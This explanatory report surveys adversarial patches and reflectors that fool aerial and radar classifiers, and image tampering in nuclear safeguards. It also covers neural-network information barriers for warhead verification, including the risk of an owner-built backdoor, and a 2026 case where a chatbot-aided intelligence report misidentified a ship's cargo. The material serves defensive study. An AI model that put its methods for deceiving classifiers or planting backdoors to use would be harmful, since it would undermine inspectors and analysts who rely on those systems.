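| 30 metres | 12% / 38% | 31% / 52% |
| 40 metres | 16% / 43% | 45% / 62% |
| 50 metres | 19% / 51% | 53% / 67% |

Designing the pattern from more views helped the attacker more than making it larger. The rates cover each whole sequence, so they appear to include the pictures used to design the patterns, which would make the four-view patterns look more effective than they are.

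The results also suggest how much repeat passes help the defender. Errors on different passes are surely not independent, because a pattern that works well on one place will tend to keep working there. If they were independent, even the most successful pattern, at 67%, would cause a wrong label on all eight passes only about 4% of the time (0.673⁸). Still, a small change in the image can make a pattern fail. In one sequence, a pattern made the classifier call a helipad an office building but failed on the next, nearly identical picture.

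The patterns existed only in the image files. To use one in practice, someone would have to build it at the size of a large roof.

### Printed patterns under a real camera

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed patterns designed to deceive a car detector and tested them on three cars. They put sheets about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs, or laid strips on the ground around the cars, and filmed from a tenth floor (40 metres up) and from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector and had designed the patterns using pictures of the same street and car park. The detector's average confidence fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car and the light. (The paper's text gives an upper figure of 85%, but the largest average fall in its results is 80%.) For one car, it fell from 0.91 to 0.29, well below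 the usual threshold for reporting a car.

The design may account for only part of that fall, because any bright pattern covering the roof makes a car look less like a car. In digital tests of the same car park, random patterns had cut confidence by 51%, more than the printed designs achieved there on two of the three cars. The outdoor trial did not test random patterns.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues at RAND describe driving a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from about 120 metres. They tried patterns up to 1.2 metres across against four versions of a detector, and found no frame in 22 video sequences where a pattern worked as intended. The same patterns worked when the team inserted them digitally into the desert footage, and some printed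 ones worked in close-up phone photographs.

The failure was most likely due to scale. The team had designed one set of patterns for satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so at the intended scale a pattern would have been 48 metres wide. The printed version was 40 times smaller. In one digital example, shrinking a pattern by about a tenth stopped it working. Du's team, by contrast, had matched the size of each pattern to a known height. The two studies are therefore compatible. Printed patterns can work when the attacker knows the detector and roughly where the camera will be, but they fail easily when those conditions change. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited resources and did not explore the possibilities systematically.

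Two papers from 2026 add better comparisons. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that a designed roof pattern cut a car detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6% in digital tests. A random pattern cut the score to 20%, so most of the drop did not depend on the pattern's design. The paper's table of physical results is identical to the one from Du's team, so it is not a second outdoor test.

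Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their decal patterns to colours a particular printer could reproduce. In simulation, a roof decal two metres wide made a segmentation program lose 69% of vehicles when the camera was almost overhead at 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, the decal's success rate fell from 29% when the camera was nearly overhead to zero at steep slants. Against four object detectors, the decal did at most 2.6 percentage points better than an ordinary marking of the same size.

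They then photographed printed decals on two model vehicles, with 21 trials in the simulated range of heights, and none of the decals worked. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is:

(1 − *p*)²¹

This falls to 5% when *p* is 13.3%, so the team gives 13.3% as an upper limit. The 21 trials therefore cannot rule out the simulation's prediction of 12.1%. They came from only seven camera positions. If trials from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from seven independent trials, and the limit rises to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues say nobody should cite their limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

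Another of their tests helps explain why digital results look so much better than physical ones. A printable pattern designed for a single picture erased 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A pattern designed to work on every vehicle, at every height and angle, erased only 3% in the same pictures. An attacker who alters a file can tailor the pattern to that picture, while one who paints a truck has to guess how the satellite will photograph it.

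Patterns that deceive a classifier are harder to make for satellite images. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the roof sheets that Du's team used would cover about four pixels by three, leaving almost no room for a design. The pattern would have to be very large, or the object would have to be a building or a ship.

### Radar images and models that answer in words

*Synthetic aperture radar* makes images by sending out microwave pulses from a moving satellite and combining the echoes. It is valuable for monitoring because it works at night and through cloud. The company ICEYE was operating 48 such satellites in June 2025, according to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*.

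An attacker can alter a vehicle's radar echo with metal reflectors, but not with a printed pattern. Lemeire and colleagues simulated an attacker who places four reflectors on and around a vehicle without knowing the satellite's viewing angle, a constraint that earlier work had avoided. When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, it misidentified the vehicle 69.1% of the time. Lemeire and colleagues write that no one has physically demonstrated such an attack.

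Attacks on radar image classifiers may be conspicuous. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) notes that radar images contain little information, so an alteration has to be strong and visible to have an effect. This is only partly reassuring, because people usually can't read radar images easily and so depend on the software, as Lemeire and colleagues point out. *SRAW-Attack* also found a classifier that relied more on the background than on the vehicle. Such a classifier can seem hard to deceive because changes to the vehicle hardly affect it, but it might fail when a launcher moves to unfamiliar ground, even without an attacker.

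Newer vision-language models can describe a satellite image or answer questions about it. *GeoThreat* (2026) tested altered images on both general models and models specialised in satellite images, and found weaknesses in both. In its method, the attacker designs the images on several substitute models so that they will also fool a model the attacker cannot inspect into giving a particular false description. This could be more harmful than a missed detection, because an analyst who reads a fluent description of an empty field may have no reason to look further.

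Models that accept instructions in words can also be unreliable when nobody has designed an attack. Shrestha and colleagues tested a model that finds whatever object the user names. An ordinary cargo marking, not optimised to deceive the model, made it miss about a third of the vehicles.

### Pictures for nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors must review large numbers of surveillance images. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested whether classifiers could safely help them. In *Deep Deception*, Farley and Katinas attacked a highly accurate model that recognises the cylinders used to store uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The model mislabelled every altered image, although people could not see the changes.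 In an earlier presentation, also called *Deep Deception* (2022), Farley, Gastelum and Shead showed that a nearly invisible change to an image could stop a model from recognising a cooling tower.

These are digital attacks on ordinary photographs, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how well painting a cylinder or deceiving a satellite would work. The attacker has to alter the image after it leaves the camera and before it reaches the classifier. This is a realistic worry in safeguards because the cameras are in the inspected state's own plants. If the camera digitally signs each picture as it is taken, as test-ban stations sign their seismic data, inspectors can detect later changes. Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a check that analyses how quickly brightness varies across a picture and can reveal alterations that people miss. It may not work against an attacker who designs the alteration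 to pass it.

Commercial satellite images are similarly vulnerable when one company takes them and another analyses them. Hartnett and colleagues mention that an attacker could alter the images as they pass between the two companies. An attacker who has broken into a military network, however, could probably do more damage in simpler ways.

### Decoys, camouflage and forged pictures

Most of the patterns in these experiments are easy to notice. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten's post for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, describes a program trained to find ten published patterns in satellite images. It scored 0.999 out of 1 on 1,029 test images, using a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A pattern that hides an aircraft from one program could therefore reveal it to another. However, this program was tested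 on the same ten patterns it was trained to find, so the score does not show that it would recognise a new one. Van Etten left stealthier designs for later work. *VFACamou* (2026) describes one, a clothing pattern meant to hide soldiers from both drone software and human observers, and reports significantly lower detection rates on eight detectors.

Old-fashioned deception works on both people and software, and requires no knowledge of the model. In 1944 the Allies moored dummy landing craft in south-eastern England to suggest that they would invade France at Calais. In 2022 Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial patterns, and that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects are less dangerous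 than academic research implies.

Camouflage and adversarial inputs overlap, because crude camouflage can also exploit a classifier's weaknesses. In 2023 Russian ground crews began laying car tyres on the wings of bombers. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. A person looking at the same image can still see a plane, so the tyres meet the definition of an adversarial input, even though the crews did not need a copy of the model to create it.

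Electronic interference, an even cruder method, can spoil a radar image, but it also reveals to the other side that there is something worth protecting. He's 2026 article cites reports from November 2023 of strange electromagnetic interference over Crimea, including one in Naval News about Russia's "invisible defenses" around Sevastopol.

Forged satellite pictures are aimed at the public, and at governments that have to judge an accusation without satellites of their own. They do not deceive sensors or classifiers. Such forgeries are older than generative AI. In November 2014 Russian state television broadcast a supposed satellite picture of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, and outside analysts soon recognised it as a composite of older images. AI lets people without editing skills make such pictures quickly. Inbox.eu reports a warning from the OECD, an organisation of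 mostly wealthy democracies, that fakes can undermine trust in satellite data generally. A government could then dismiss a real, incriminating picture as a fake.

The same OECD report, which David quotes in a column for Space.com, says that better optics, cloud computing and AI have "democratized" access to satellite data. Wider access makes forgeries easier to expose, since several companies may have photographed the same place on the same day. If none did, and the supposed launcher could have driven away since, a new picture cannot show whether it was there. A company's digital signature would prove that it had issued a picture, but few people who see the picture on social media would check the signature.

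### What the defences leave open

Zhang and colleagues expect that combining different sensors would reduce the risk from adversarial attacks. A roof painted to fool an image classifier looks normal on radar, and reflectors that confuse a radar classifier may be visible in a photograph. However, a full-size metal decoy could look real to both sensors, and an ordinary shed hides a launcher from a camera. If a missile-warning crew waits for two sensors to agree, an attack becomes easier to hide, because the attacker only has to fool one of them. Image analysts usually have time to look again whenever the sensors disagree.

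Repeat passes give the defender images from new angles and in new light, and the printed patterns worked poorly under those changes. They can also expose a decoy that never moves and has no tyre tracks around it. But orbits are predictable, so the inspected state can keep an object under cover until a satellite has passed. More satellites shorten the time it has to move the object unseen, but they produce more images for the software to sort.

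Human review works much better against decoys than against hidden objects. In RAND's scenario, people check only the objects that the software has detected. They may notice that a launcher is made of wood, but they never receive the picture in which the software missed a real one. Analysts can partly correct this by checking a random sample of the rejected pictures. Suppose they check 1% and a hidden launcher stays in one place. After 30 passes, the chance that they have checked at least one picture of it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, and after 69 passes it is about 50%. They must also recognise the launcher in the picture. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, once an attack is discovered, developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing it as a software update takes hours. The time needed to discover the attack varies much more, because it depends on luck, statistical alerts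 and how often people check rejected pictures.

Jingjie He's proposed defence includes controlling the training data, which protects against tampering with files and labels. This is difficult in nuclear monitoring, where relevant pictures are rare. Gastelum, Shead and Rushdi (2021), in *A Large Safeguards-informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset For Computer Vision Research And Development*, explain that commercial secrecy and the sensitivity of the equipment limit the supply, and that labelling requires experts, who make mistakes and disagree. A state that is short of examples will be tempted to accept them from outside. RAND also considered splitting the training data to build several models, so that a spare could replace a stolen one. It found that splitting usually does more harm than good, because each model learns from less data and is easier to attack.

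The inspected state can mislead a classifier even if the training images are perfectly guarded, because it decides what stands in the open when the satellite passes. If it parks convincing dummy launchers where satellites can photograph them, and the other side's experts label them as real, the classifier will learn to find dummies. An audit of the data's origin would find nothing wrong, because nobody would have altered a file. To discover the mistake, the experts would need evidence from another source about whether the launchers in the images were real.

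## Neural networks that confirm a nuclear warhead without revealing its design

A satellite can photograph a missile but cannot show whether it carries a nuclear warhead. Inspectors who stand next to the missile can measure its radiation, but a good measurement also reveals details of the warhead's design. Gamma rays reveal which isotopes an object contains and what surrounds them, and an image made with neutrons reveals the object's shape. Nuclear states keep these details secret, in most cases even from allies.

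A treaty that limited warheads, and not only missiles, would need a way to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle 100 warheads and presents 100 sealed containers. The inspectors want to know that each one holds a real warhead, because the state could hand over fakes and keep the originals. The state wants them to learn nothing else. Neither side can simply trust an instrument the other built, because the state could rig it to report a warhead every time, and the inspectors could rig it to record the design.

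### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The United States and the Soviet Union solved an easier version of this problem under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union planned to station at former SS-20 bases. American negotiators feared that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. They argued that inspectors could tell the two apart only by the number of warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The SS-20 had three and the SS-25 had one, so the treaty let inspectors measure the fast neutrons from the canister.

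In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark measurements at one base of each type, and Soviet escorts confirmed the data on the spot. A missile passed if a later reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

The United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* set out a procedure for establishing trust in the detector. The inspecting side brought three detectors. The inspected side chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it before deciding whether to allow the type. It could also partly dismantle the other two while the inspectors watched. The inspectors then tested the detectors to make sure the examination had not damaged them. Between inspections, the detectors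 stayed in sealed containers in a room that could be opened only with a key from each side.

This worked because the measurement only had to be rough. Three similar warheads emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one, far outside a 50% margin. A neutron count from outside the canister revealed so little that both sides kept the data. If there was any doubt, someone could look inside. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the neutron measurement as the only verification provision in the treaty that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components. Neutron detectors had an even more limited use under New START, where they confirmed only that certain objects were not nuclear, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018).

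### Two tests for an information barrier

Confirming that an object is a warhead requires a measurement that reveals more about its design, and inspectors cannot open the warhead to settle doubts. The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, equipment that measures the object and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

A barrier has to pass two tests. The inspectors must be able to trust that a green light means a warhead, and the owner must be able to trust that nothing but the light gets out. The owner's condition can be written as a probability:

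P(design | output) = P(design)

Seeing the output should not help anyone guess the design. No useful barrier meets this condition perfectly, because even a truthful green light rules out designs without the material in question. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on what the output may reveal.

Engineers have built barriers of this kind since the 1990s, and they differ in how they decide on the answer. An *attribute* system checks for a property that warheads have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A *template* system compares the object with a reference warhead and reports whether they match. Padilla, Komkov and colleagues (2023) explain the trade-off in *List Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*. A template system needs almost no information about the warhead, but its result is reliable only if the reference is a real warhead. An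 attribute system needs no reference, but usually has to take and analyse a more sensitive measurement.

Most of these systems record the secret data electronically and then withhold them from the inspectors. The owner therefore has to worry that a hidden circuit could leak the data, and the inspectors that one could falsify the result. Because no inspector may look at the data, software also has to interpret them without human help. Marshall, Komkov and Brubaker (2023), in *Object Detection of Components in a Radiograph for Treaty Verification*, note that no widely accepted method yet exists for interpreting X-ray images this way. Machine learning is one candidate method.

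### The buffered classifier

*Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification* (Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) proposes an instrument that never records the secret measurement. A gamma-ray detector registers photons one at a time, each as an electrical pulse whose height gives the photon's energy. Software normally counts the pulses in thousands of energy channels, and the resulting spectrum is the secret the owner has to protect.

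The buffered classifier, which the team developed mainly at Sandia, handles each pulse as it arrives and then discards it. It keeps a short list of numbers called the buffer. A pulse in a given channel adds a fixed amount, or weight, to each of them. After an agreed number of pulses the measurement stops, and a small neural network reads the buffer and reports whether the source is weapons-grade. The inspectors see only that answer. If *x*ᵢ is the number of pulses in channel *i*, the final value of buffer number *j* is:

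*a*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight and *b*ⱼ is a constant. Because this is a sum, adding up the weights pulse by pulse gives the same result as applying them to the whole spectrum at the end. The developers can therefore train the program on complete simulated spectra and use it on single pulses.

A small example shows how the buffer loses information. Suppose there are three energy channels and the buffer holds two numbers. A low-energy pulse adds (2, 0), a medium one adds (1, 1) and a high one adds (0, 2). One low and one high pulse leave the buffer at (2, 2), and so do two medium pulses, so someone who reads the buffer can't tell which pair the detector recorded. The real program takes in 8,127 of the detector's energy channels, and its most accurate version reduced them to 1,024 numbers.

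The training used no secret data. The team generated one category with a published recipe that places random spherical shells of uranium or plutonium inside random shielding and uses no weapon designs. The other category contained 184 medical, industrial and natural isotopes in various mixtures, along with uranium and plutonium below weapons grade. The team used 72,857 simulated spectra for training and 8,096 for testing.

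Training aimed both to get the category right and to make the spectrum hard to recover. To measure the second, the team reconstructed the spectrum from the buffer with a standard mathematical method and calculated the average squared difference from the original. A larger difference means less leakage.

Protecting the spectrum reduced accuracy surprisingly little. The last row of the table comes from a simpler program by Padilla and colleagues that uses no neural network. Each pulse raises or lowers four running scores, and the highest score determines the category.

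| What the instrument keeps | Correct answers on simulated sources |
|---|---|
| The whole spectrum | 89% |
| A buffer of 1,024 numbers | 86% |
| Four running scores | 83% |

The tests behind the last row used a different set of spectra, so the comparison is rough. The simpler program also has an advantage not shown in the table, since a physicist from either side can plot its weights against energy and see which gamma rays count for and against a warhead.

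The evidence on leakage does not fully support the word "irreversible". Human analysts could not identify any of the reconstructed spectra they saw, but Komkov and colleagues report this result for buffers of up to 512 numbers, and their most accurate model uses a buffer twice that size. They left a proof of irreversibility for later work. A thief who obtained the buffer's contents would not have to rebuild the spectrum from nothing. He could simulate many plausible designs, calculate the buffer each would produce, and see which came closest. The four running scores would give him much less to work with.

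An accuracy of 86% means about one wrong answer in seven, too many for a treaty. Repeating the measurement would not help much, because the simulated spectra contained no random noise and the errors come from sources that look alike to the program. In the simpler version, the most common error was mistaking other sources for highly enriched uranium. Much of the test material was uranium just below the 90% threshold, which looks almost the same as uranium just above it. Moving the threshold or adding a neutron detector might therefore raise the accuracy considerably. A summary of the project's final report, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues' *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, gives an accuracy of over 90% but still describes the central problem as building a barrier that the other side can authenticate.

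These first tests did not include the noise, drifting calibration and changing background radiation that would affect real detectors. Recognising weapons-grade material, as the program does, is also not enough to confirm a warhead for the treaty, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium in a box could pass the same test.

### Comparing two objects without measuring either

Physicists at Princeton avoided both the electronics and the trained model. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a physical zero-knowledge proof, in which the owner shows that two objects are identical without revealing anything else about them.

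The method uses tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. Suppose a neutron beam makes 1,200 bubbles in a tube when nothing is in the way, and 500 when the reference warhead is. The owner privately exposes the tube to enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles before the inspection. The inspectors then place it behind the object they want to check. If the object is the same as the reference, the beam adds about 500 bubbles, for a total of about 1,200. Every other tube also ends up at about 1,200, whatever the warhead's design, so the picture is blank. The random scatter around 1,200 is also the same as it would be with no object there, so the inspectors can't learn anything about the design from the noise either.

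An owner with fakes could preload the tubes to match the fakes. To prevent this, the owner has to supply a set of tubes for every object, including the reference, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which object. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, worked out the odds for a cheat who presents one real reference and fakes for all the rest, with tubes to match. If there are *n* objects in all, and a mismatch escapes notice with probability *β*, then:

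P(cheat succeeds) = 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *β*

With ten objects and a *β* of 10%, this comes to 19%. Three independent rounds would cut it to 0.7%. Cheating also risks revealing something about the owner's objects, because a mismatch produces a picture that is no longer blank.

Philippe and colleagues tested this with seven tubes and an arrangement of steel and aluminium cubes under a metal hood. When the inspected object matched the reference, the result was flat to within the expected noise. They then swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube and took one away, and the tubes clearly detected all three changes. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was borderline, since noise alone would produce a deviation that large 1.3% of the time. They tested one angle and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

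Sandia National Laboratories has built a different instrument on the same principle, CONFIDANTE, which it introduced in *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*. CONFIDANTE compares two objects at once. A rotating mask lets neutrons from one spot on the first object through just when it blocks those from the matching spot on the second, so identical objects produce a steady count. If the objects were slightly misaligned, the count would vary, and the variation could reveal something about their shape. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports correct results with such an imager for both matching and non-matching cases, and describes procedures meant to get it accepted in nuclear facilities. The imager relies on neutrons that the objects emit on their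 own. Plutonium emits plenty of these, but highly enriched uranium emits very few.

All these comparisons need a reference warhead that the inspectors trust is real. If the reference is a fake, other fakes that match it will pass. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, suggested that inspectors pick a deployed missile at random, at short notice, and use its warhead as the reference. Padilla and colleagues object that this could work only for land-based missiles that satellites watch constantly, and not for bombs, cruise missiles or submarine weapons, which the owner can move unseen. The proposal also involves scanning only the *pit*, the warhead's fissile core, which the owner would have to remove in private and could tamper with before putting it in the box.

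### The scheme of the China Institute of Atomic Energy

In April 2025, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing proposed replacing the reference warhead with a neural network. Their paper, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, lists three objections to reference warheads: inspectors cannot be sure that one is genuine, it might leak secrets during the inspection, and it can confirm only warheads of the same design.

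The instrument exposes the warhead to neutrons that are energetic enough to split uranium-235 but mostly too slow to split uranium-238. Neutrons from the resulting fissions then reach a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the warhead's owner has plugged in a secret random pattern. Behind the wall, a grid of 1,024 bubble detectors counts the neutrons that get through. The counts would clearly show a round object if the wall were not there, but the wall turns them into an irregular pattern that changes with the arrangement of the plugs. The network takes the counts and outputs 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake.

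Both sides help produce the training data, which come from simulations. The inspected state declares data about its nuclear material, and the inspectors use the declaration to build computer models under that state's supervision. The two sides then work together to run the simulations, train the network and seal the finished program. For the inspection, they jointly prepare numbered plugs and detectors and spot-check them at random. The inspected state builds the wall, and the inspectors switch on the source and run the program.

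The published example is a simplified uranium weapon with 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, taken from a 1990 American-Soviet study. One fake has its uranium-235 content reduced to 49%, and another is missing 4 kilograms of uranium. Lyu and colleagues say that the network distinguishes real weapons from fakes, but they give no accuracy rate or number of samples, and they withhold the other designs as secret. The example fakes let visibly fewer neutrons through, so adding up the neutron counts might also have caught them, but the paper does not compare the network with this simpler method.

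The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the right mass and enrichment as a real warhead. Lyu and colleagues present this as a strength, because a network that cannot distinguish a warhead from loose pieces has presumably learned nothing about the design. That is a fair argument for secrecy, but it also means the scheme can confirm only that the uranium is present, not that it is in a warhead. A state could hand over uranium from its stockpile and keep its weapons. Whether this matters depends on the treaty. If the aim is to reduce the amount of weapons material, handing over loose pieces serves it as well as handing over a warhead.

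The scheme is probably not a zero-knowledge protocol. In such a protocol, as with the red and green balls, a cheater has to guess again in every round, so repeating the test soon exposes them. Repetition adds much less assurance in the warhead scheme, because a fake that the network has wrongly learned to accept would probably pass behind every wall.

Repeated runs could also weaken the secrecy. The inspectors have access to the neutron counts because they feed them into the program. If they kept the counts from many runs with different walls, the random patterns would tend to average out, and the round outline might reappear. Lyu and colleagues do not test for this. The Princeton method has a milder version of the same risk, since small errors in the preloaded tubes could add up to a faint picture after many inspections, but the owner can reduce those errors by measuring the reference more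 carefully.

Press coverage made the project sound more advanced than it is. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports later in the article that the scheme had completed only its first step. The system has been used only in simulation, and the American work on neural networks for the same purpose appeared two years earlier.

### Can one side check a network trained on the other's secrets?

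If the owner trained such a network on measurements of its own warheads, which is the obvious way to make it accurate, the inspectors could not check it. They could not see the training data, so they could not tell whether the owner had labelled fakes as real or built in a backdoor that turns the light green on a chosen signal. A cryptographic proof that the agreed network produced the answer would not help, because the fault would be in the agreed network. The owner also could not safely hand over the network for study, because trained models can reveal facts about their training data, as the experiments with satellite images of three cities showed.

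The Sandia teams answer the objection by using no secret information. Anyone can follow the published method, so each side could generate its own spectra, train its own copy of the program and compare the two. This resolves the objection for the training data, but it is still unclear whether a program trained on random shells would recognise a real warhead.

Joint training, the Chinese answer, deals with hidden tampering but not with a false declaration. One of the fakes in the paper is a warhead with 8 kilograms of uranium instead of 12. If the owner had declared 8 kilograms at the start, the joint simulations could have labelled the same object as real, and the owner could have kept 4 kilograms from each warhead. Inspectors know roughly how much uranium a weapon needs, which limits how much an owner could under-declare, but they have no measurement to check the declaration against. An honest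 declaration could also reveal secrets, because attributes specific enough to describe real warheads may themselves be secret, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out.

A third answer comes from Romania. In *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, Turturica and Iancu (2023) trained a network only to judge whether two measurements came from the same kind of object. Most of this task isn't specific to warheads, so they could train the network on simulated objects with random shapes and materials. *Homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, keeps the measurements secret. An independent authority would own the network and see only encrypted data.

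The encrypted version was tested on 34 pairs of simulated measurements based on a Soviet warhead, and the set was run 16 times because the encryption adds noise. It was right 93.4% of the time, never passing a hoax but rejecting 22.5% of the genuine matches. These percentages imply that the set contained 10 genuine pairs and 24 hoaxes. Catching all 24 hoaxes is encouraging, though a network that missed one hoax in ten would still catch all 24 about 8% of the time. The encryption software could handle only a small network, which used data from a single point on the object. The same network made no mistakes without encryption, so better software should help.

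This is the best of the three answers to the objection about secret data, but it again requires a reference warhead. Turturica and Iancu assume that the inspectors arrive with a genuine warhead authenticated "by other means".

Better training data cannot resolve the conflict between restricting access to the network and letting both sides inspect it. Turturica and Iancu acknowledge that an owner with full access could calculate altered spectra that the network would misclassify, so they want to restrict access. They also argue that most such spectra would not correspond to any object that someone could build. But the Sandia approach relies on letting both sides see everything to build trust. An owner with an open program, a weapons laboratory and several years could search by computer for the cheapest object that passes as a warhead. The bubble detectors are less exposed to this because their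 rule is public and simple, the inspectors choose the angle and neutron energy at the last moment, and a fake has to resemble the reference in every view they might pick.

Physical comparison therefore looks like the better choice for a treaty that covers a few known designs, if inspectors can obtain a credible reference. A trained classifier makes more sense where no reference exists, or where the treaty limits material rather than weapons. In those cases, there is a strong case for using the four running scores instead of the neural networks. They did three percentage points worse than the buffered classifier in a rough comparison, but both sides can read every one of their weights.

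No published test of these classifiers has used a real warhead. A warhead's owner could run such a test in a closed building and release only the share of objects classified correctly, but the inspectors would then have to trust the owner about which objects were warheads.

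## The AI-written report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, a report written by a language model nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Unlike a language model, which produces sentences, a warhead classifier produces one of two results, and both sides can agree in advance what each one means.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot's help, and that the chatbot had misidentified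 the cargo.

According to the full article, which nuclear-news reposted, the analyst worked at a special operations command and asked the chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached its conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

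### Four anonymous sources

CNN's account rests on unnamed people, and not all of it has the same support:

| What CNN reported | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | 2 |
| Military aircraft were in the air | 2 |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | 1 |
| Chatbots have made similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | 1 |

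The planned interception is the best-supported part of the account. The claim that it almost started a war is one person's judgement, but it is plausible, since China might well have responded to armed Americans on one of its ships. Biddle (2026) goes much further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction.

CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official said the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

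The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the reporting on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon appears to have published no account of the incident since.

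Members of Congress have repeated the story without adding evidence. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter cites "a public report" and calls the error a "potential" hallucination. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that two House Democrats cited CNN's article in October when they requested a White House briefing by November 11. All these documents trace back to one source, as did the three matching screens of November 1979.

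### Where the error entered

The error arose when the chatbot interpreted records about the ship and produced a wrong statement about its cargo. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that anyone forged the manifest, planted a false message or tampered with the chatbot, so the data may have been authentic and the software exactly what its supplier said it was.

Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented something or read too much into real evidence. To illustrate the second possibility, suppose the manifest lists vacuum pumps, which food factories and uranium enrichment plants both use, and an intercept shows that the buyer once dealt with a sanctioned company. Both records are accurate, but a chatbot combining them might write that the pumps could serve an enrichment programme. When the analyst asks for a standard report, the next draft might drop the word "could"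 and present the possibility as fact.

The standard format then hid how the analyst had reached the finding. Officers trust such reports because they assume a trained person has weighed the sources. NORAD's test messages caused a similar problem in June 1980 because they were formatted like real warnings.

A person was in charge at every step, as Biddle emphasises, but the analyst passed the error on. Officials caught it only when they asked how the report had been made. CNN does not say why they asked. It may have been a routine check before a boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, although very late. But if someone just happened to be curious, the next false report could get through.

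China would have seen none of this. If American forces had boarded the ship and found no nuclear components, the United States could have explained that a chatbot had made a mistake. China would have had no way to check that explanation, and a government that wanted a pretext for searching Chinese ships could give the same one.

### Why this is harder to check than a classifier

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, so developers can test it on thousands of labelled examples and count the mistakes, as the Sandia team did with its simulated radiation sources. A chatbot's reports are harder to score because it can write anything. If 19 of a report's 20 claims are correct, the person scoring it has to decide how much the error matters. Analysts also phrase their questions differently and supply different documents, so a good score on one set of questions may be a poor guide to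 how well the chatbot will answer the next one.

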